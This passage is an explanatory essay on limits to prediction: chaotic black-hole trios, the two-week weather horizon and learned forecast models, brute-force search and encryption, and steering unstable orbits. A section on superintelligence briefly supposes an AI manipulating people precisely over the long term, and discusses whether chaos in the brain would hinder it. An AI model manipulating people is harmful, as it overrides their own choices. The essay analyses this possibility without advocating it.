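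About half of the trios failed to return when the calculations had roughly the accuracy of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The researchers then calculated with up to 70 digits of accuracy, and the share of failures fell very slowly. By their fitted formula, making the arithmetic 10²⁰ times more accurate would still leave about a quarter of the failures.

For three black holes that each have a million times the Sun's mass and start about three light years apart with no overall rotation, the formula implies that up to 5% of trios would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down at that length. If it does, no computer could predict how those trios end. The formula was fitted to simulations, and the estimate covers only trios without rotation.

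From other starting positions, a tiny error doesn't change the outcome. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports regions of these positions among the chaotic ones at every scale, even when neighbouring starting points were 1/320 of a Planck length apart. Statistical results can also be reliable when individual ones aren't. When Boekholt and colleagues compared their least and most accurate runs, the same trio often lasted for very different times, but the overall spread of lifetimes was indistinguishable.

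### Why weather forecasts have a horizon

In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, data 10²⁰ times finer would extend a forecast by 66 doublings, or 11 months. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that finer data can't extend forecasts that far, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones.

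In ordinary turbulence, each halving of a swirl's size cuts the time an error takes to spread to swirls twice as large by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. If the last step, to weather systems 5,000 kilometres across, takes a time T, the whole journey from infinitely small swirls takes:

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7T

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, so there is a limit to how far ahead a forecast can work, however good the data. If T is five days, the limit is 13.5 days. Data with a resolution of 1.2 kilometres already comes within 76 minutes of it. Even a millimetre grid, which would take seven times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth to run, could therefore extend the forecast by little more than an hour.

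The five days are only an illustration, and Lorenz's model was too simple to give a reliable number. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, note that the model left out some of the processes that drive and damp storms, as Lorenz later acknowledged. They trace the familiar two-week limit to Charney's study instead. More realistic models give similar figures. One study they cite found that cutting today's errors in the starting data to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others, using almost perfect starting data, found limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days in them.

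### A challenge from learned models

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit using GraphCast, DeepMind's learned weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. A set of 61 forecasts that used more precise arithmetic and a longer period of known weather kept some skill for 33 days.

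GraphCast, a learned weather model, can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from the right starting state. But researchers found that state by using the later weather they were trying to predict, and nobody knows how to find it in advance. Some of their adjustments to the starting state also made up for GraphCast's own faults. The same starting states improved the forecasts of Pangu-Weather, another learned model, by at most 21%.

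Learned models may also be unusually stable. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, find that these models lack the rapid error growth Lorenz described, because their training data leaves out small and fast motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the forecast by different amounts of time at each step. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps, though the one-hour version's errors grew more like those in a physics-based model.

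They suggest that a learned model learns the average effect of small swirls without tracking them, and so avoids the errors that tracking brings. That would explain how less detail can give a better forecast. They also think the theory of weather predictability should be re-examined. For now, two weeks is a good estimate of how far ahead daily weather can be forecast, but it is less certain than a limit such as Landauer's.

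The horizon applies to the weather on a particular day, such as whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July next year. We can still predict that July will probably be warmer than January.

### Trying every case

A circuit with n on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Since 10²⁰ is about 2⁶⁶, a computer 10²⁰ times as fast can test every setting of a circuit with only 66 more switches in the same time.

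Bremermann gave this argument its most extreme form in 1962. He imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit for as long as the Earth has existed, and estimated that it would have processed fewer than 10⁹³ bits. If the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, the total is about 10⁹². A circuit with 309 on-off switches has slightly more than 10⁹³ possible settings, so even this computer couldn't test them all.

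Machines limited by energy fall far short of that:

| Machine | Settings tested | Most switches it can test fully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest AI site of 2026 for a year, one FLOP per test | 3 × 10²⁸ | 94 |
| The Earth's 1% heat budget for a year, one bit erasure per test | 1.3 × 10⁴³ | 143 |
| The Sun's output at 300 K for a year, one bit erasure per test | 4 × 10⁵⁴ | 181 |
| Bremermann's Earth | 10⁹³ | 308 |

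The second and third rows assume irreversible logic at the Landauer limit, with one erasure per test. One erasure is very optimistic, but a thousand per test would lower the result by only ten switches. Trying every 256-bit encryption key is a similar problem, and would take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²² years.

Quantum computers would help, but not enough to make such searches easy. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in about √N steps, so the same number of steps can handle twice as many switches. Researchers have proved that no quantum computer can do much better on a problem with no structure to exploit.

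For 309 switches, Grover's method takes about 2.5 × 10⁴⁶ steps. A machine taking 10¹⁵ steps a second, about the fastest rate for a bit in ordinary matter, would need 8 × 10²³ years. Adding machines helps less than in an ordinary search, because a million quantum computers sharing the work finish only a thousand times faster.

### Finding structure instead

Engineers test circuits without trying every setting. Suppose the 309-switch circuit is meant to show whether an odd number of switches is on. It can be built from 308 small gates, each combining two signals into one. Each gate has four possible inputs, so someone who can see the wiring can check every gate with 1,232 tests. If the gates and wiring are right, the circuit works. Bremermann similarly concluded from his own number that hard problems need ingenuity more than sheer quantity of processing.

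Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that closely matched today and see what happened next. People mistook this limit on one method for a limit on forecasting from data in general. Learned models work with about 40 years of data because they learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another.

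Some problems, though, may have no structure that a faster method could exploit. Cryptographers design encryption so that an attacker can find no method much faster than trying every key. Most of them expect good ciphers to resist attack, but nobody has proved that they will, so a superintelligence might find a weakness that people have missed.

### Facts that computing cannot supply

No amount of computing can break a one-time pad, a kind of encryption that combines a message with a random key of the same length. The sender and receiver use each key only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would produce the same encrypted text, so an attacker who tried every key would get every possible message and have no way to tell which is real.

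Missing measurements create a similar problem. Suppose a guardian is looking for one person among eight billion, all equally likely at first. Twenty yes-or-no clues can narrow the search to about 7,600 people on average, and identifying the person takes at least 33 clues. A better reasoner can choose more informative clues, but it can't get more than 20 bits of information from 20 of them.

However, people can often learn more from data they already have. In 1801 astronomers observed the dwarf planet Ceres for about six weeks before losing it in the Sun's glare. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss used those few observations to predict where it would reappear, and astronomers found it close to that position. Better calculation helped them find Ceres again, but it couldn't have revealed Ceres before anyone had seen it. Likewise, calculation alone can't reveal the thousands of near-Earth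 asteroids that astronomers have yet to find.

Some facts also take time to emerge. If researchers want to know whether a new vaccine still protects people after five years, they can learn a lot from older vaccines and from blood tests, but the direct test takes five years. Faster computing can reduce the number of experiments needed and analyze the results immediately, but it can't speed up the changes in people's immunity over those five years.

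### What chaos implies for superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos puts a low ceiling on some abilities, however intelligent the AI. They accept that a superintelligence could predict the statistics of many chaotic systems better than people can. But some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between different kinds of behaviour, so even their statistics may be unpredictable.

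The human brain may be partly chaotic, with random motion at the scale of atoms sometimes changing what a person does. If so, a superintelligence couldn't always predict that person, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. The evidence is incomplete. According to a page on the AI Impacts wiki, the brain can behave chaotically or regularly at most scales, so it is hard to show an unbroken chain from atoms to behaviour. According to the same page, people might be controllable even if they aren't predictable.

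*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* responds to arguments of this kind by pointing out that if living in a chaotic world made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. The post argues that what matters is how much predictable structure people have yet to discover, and that there is no good reason to assume little remains. This is a strong reply to the view that chaos would keep AI near the human level, but a weaker one to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some particular predictions are impossible.

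Heninger's own example shows that such a limit may matter little. He points out that professional pinball players avoid the disks. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that score well and return it. A player can therefore get a high score even though nobody can predict 30 bounces between the disks.

### Steering without a long forecast

An unpredictable system is therefore not necessarily uncontrollable. The reply quotes a line it attributes to von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits chaos research with methods for controlling chaos.

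The James Webb Space Telescope orbits near a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, on the side away from the Sun. Such orbits are unstable, and a small error in position grows by a factor of 2.7 about every 23 days. At that rate, if ground controllers know the telescope's position to within 10 kilometres and don't correct its course, the error would reach 100,000 kilometres in about seven months. Tracking it 10²⁰ times more accurately would add only about three years.

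Small corrections work much better. Suppose the controllers fire the thrusters every 21 days:

1. An error of 10 kilometres grows to about 25 kilometres between corrections.
2. In a simplified model, sending the telescope back towards its orbit takes a change in speed of 2x/τ, where x is the error and τ is the Lyapunov time. Here that is about 2.5 centimetres per second.
3. After the correction, the remaining error is again about 10 kilometres, because that is how well the controllers know the position.
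4. Seventeen corrections a year add up to about 0.4 metres per second, less than walking pace.

The telescope can stay in place for as long as it has fuel, although nobody could forecast its uncontrolled path for even a year. Any laptop can easily do the calculations. If controllers waited 100 days between corrections, each correction would have to be much larger, and fuel use would rise about sixfold. By observing the telescope frequently, controllers can manage without long forecasts or strong thrusters.

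Steering does require other things:

- **Sensors.** Somebody has to measure the error before it grows too large.
- **Energy.** When the fuel runs out, the telescope will drift away, however good the computers are.
- **Access.** The thrusters have to be on the telescope, and the controllers need a working radio link and permission to use it.

The same approach would be far harder to apply to the weather. The telescope has essentially one unstable direction of motion, while the atmosphere has an enormous number, and its smallest swirls change within seconds. A controller would need sensors and machines almost everywhere. Protecting people from a storm is easier than steering it, partly because defenses such as a well-built sea wall work even when no one can predict the date of the next flood.

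Steering also fails if the harm comes faster than the correction. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week, so a health agency that responds a week late has five times as many cases. An explosion leaves no time for correction, so the only useful action is to prevent it.

### The attacker's limits

Attackers face the same limits as defenders. Someone who releases a virus can't predict exactly whom it will infect, and someone who builds a new weapon has to test it to be sure it works. An attacker also can't try every 256-bit key, even with the Sun's entire energy output.

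These shared limits can still favour one side. Encryption favours the defender, because each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the owner. Secrecy often favours the attacker, who needs to find only one unguarded laboratory while the guardian has to watch them all. An attacker could even choose the day by tossing a coin. No amount of computing would predict the result, so the guardian would have to keep watch every day.
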